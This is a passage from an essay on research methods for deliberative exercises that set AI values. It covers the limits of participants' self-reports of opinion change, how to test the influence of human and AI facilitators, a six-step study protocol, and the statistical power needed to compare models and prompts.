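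The scoring is uncertain as well. When four graduate students judged whether 40 of the statements supported or opposed a policy, all four agreed on only 15. The language model's ratings were usually at least as close to the average of three students as the fourth student's were, so the model may be an adequate coder, though the quality it is coding is rather vague.

Ratings at each stage help to show when an influence occurred. In the experiment on AI-guided reflection, a chatbot effect appeared in the rating taken before the discussion but not in the total change in ratings. An exercise on values could collect private ratings after the briefing, after the discussion and after participants see the summary. Each extra questionnaire might affect later answers, so a random half of the groups could skip the middle ones. If both halves gave similar final ratings, the extra questionnaires probably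 did not affect them.

A follow-up survey some weeks later would detect delayed changes like those Sanchini describes. The survey-only group has to answer it too, because news about AI could change everyone's views in the meantime.

### What participants notice about themselves

Two Finnish mini-publics provide a reason not to rely on asking participants whether and why they changed their minds, although this would be simpler. In 2006, 135 people discussed nuclear power, and in 2012, 207 people discussed immigration policy. Researchers compared participants' own reports of change with their answers to policy questions before and after the discussions.

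About a fifth of the participants in each discussion said that their position had changed, but these reports correlated only weakly with the measured changes. The correlation with overall movement for or against was 0.07 in the nuclear discussion and 0.19 in the immigration discussion. The correlation with switching sides was slightly higher (0.19 and 0.24), so people noticed reversals a little better. People who had become more extreme were less likely than others to report a change (correlations of −0.32 and −0.20).

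Some of this mismatch may come from the wording. A woman who moves from mild to strong opposition can truthfully say her position is the same, because she is still opposed. Errors in the questionnaires also weaken every correlation, so people may be more aware of their changes than these figures suggest. Even so, a researcher who counted only self-reported changes would miss many changes, especially moves toward an extreme.

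Participants can also misjudge what a facilitator contributes. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, many of those who preferred an AI facilitator said it made the discussion more inclusive, but participants took turns no more equally with it than without it. Those who called it inclusive may have meant that it acknowledged what they said, which is valuable, but their comments are not evidence of equal participation.

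Participants' reasons do not show what caused their views to change. A participant cannot explain a change she hasn't noticed. Even if she has noticed it, she may name only the last argument she heard, and she cannot mention a private prompt that the software sent to her neighbour.

Participants' stated reasons are better evidence of facilitator influence when researchers compare them across randomly assigned groups. Suppose 40% of people in groups with active facilitators explain their final rating by saying that someone alone and in shock cannot take in bad news, compared with 10% in groups with passive facilitators. The active style probably made that reason more common, even if nobody remembers where it came from. Transcripts could show whether facilitators raised it themselves or asked questions that led participants to raise it.

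### A protocol for an exercise on AI values

An organiser who wanted public guidance on painful truths could proceed as follows:

1. Write the questions before recruiting anyone. Participants rate how often the assistant should tell the truth, say which value comes first, say whether a reasonable person could rank the values differently, and say whether users should have a choice. Name one answer as the main outcome and register the analysis publicly.
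2. Recruit at least twelve facilitators, record their own answers and their preferred style, and train them all in both styles.
3. Randomly assign participants to groups, and groups to facilitators and styles. Each facilitator leads equal numbers of active and passive groups, in random order. Other people answer only the surveys, or only read the briefing and answer the surveys.
4. Within each style, reverse the order of the arguments in half of the groups.
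5. Decide in advance what happens if a facilitator falls ill, and record who actually led each group.
6. Tell participants at the start that facilitators will work in different ways, and explain the differences at the end.

A study of AI facilitators needs several models and prompts, because running one model in a thousand groups still tests only one facilitator. If a company tested an active prompt on one model and a passive prompt on another, and models varied as much as the facilitators in the invented trial, the standard error could not fall below √(2 × 0.04), or about 0.28, however many groups took part. Using the same model for both prompts avoids this problem, but the result might hold only for that model or that wording.

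The organiser could instead cross three models with two styles and write two versions of the prompt for each style. Running two groups of eight people for each of the 12 combinations would again require 192 people. That is enough to estimate the average style effect roughly, but too few to compare that effect between models. With the same group and individual variances as before, the difference between two models' style effects would have a standard error of 0.42. Reducing it to 0.15 would require about 184 groups, or nearly 1,500 people.

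A larger study can still have few people in each comparison. The six models in *DeliberationBench* had similar effects, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. The difference between two models on one proposal would therefore have a standard error of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The models differed significantly on one topic (p = 0.01), but across 12 topics, at least one such result would occur 11% of the time even if the models were identical.

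Summaries are easier to test, because organisers can run the same transcript through each model and prompt ten times without recruiting anyone. If six of the ten summaries put honesty first and four put autonomy first, the principle depends partly on which run the organisers used. They cannot replay a whole discussion this way, because different questions would have drawn different answers from the participants.

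The organiser should publish the briefing, scripts, complete prompts, coding rules and every draft of the summary, along with the transcripts if participants consent. For an AI facilitator, the record should include the exact model version, its settings and the session dates, because companies update and withdraw models. The results should include how many people dropped out of each condition and the average for each facilitator, identified by a code number.

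Those averages will differ even if facilitators have no influence. In the invented trial, each of the six facilitators led 32 people in four groups, so each average would have a standard error of 0.21 standard deviations. The highest and lowest averages would typically be about half a standard deviation apart by chance alone. Researchers should therefore estimate how much facilitators vary, with a margin of error, rather than rank them.

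If facilitators seem to influence the results, the organiser's report should depend on whether that influence changes the conclusion. If every facilitator's groups favour the same principle to different degrees, the organiser can recommend that principle and state the range of support. If some facilitators' groups put honesty first and others' put kindness first, the overall average describes neither set of groups. The organiser should publish both conclusions with the reasons for each, and invite people from both kinds of group to examine them together.

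Such a disagreement would not yet count as "contested" in the scheme Beltoft and colleagues propose for AI constitutions, because it varies with the facilitator and may not reflect the views of any constituency. An accurate label would be "depends on facilitation". A developer who needs a rule before the groups meet again can adopt one provisionally, but should state that the company, not the participants, chose it.
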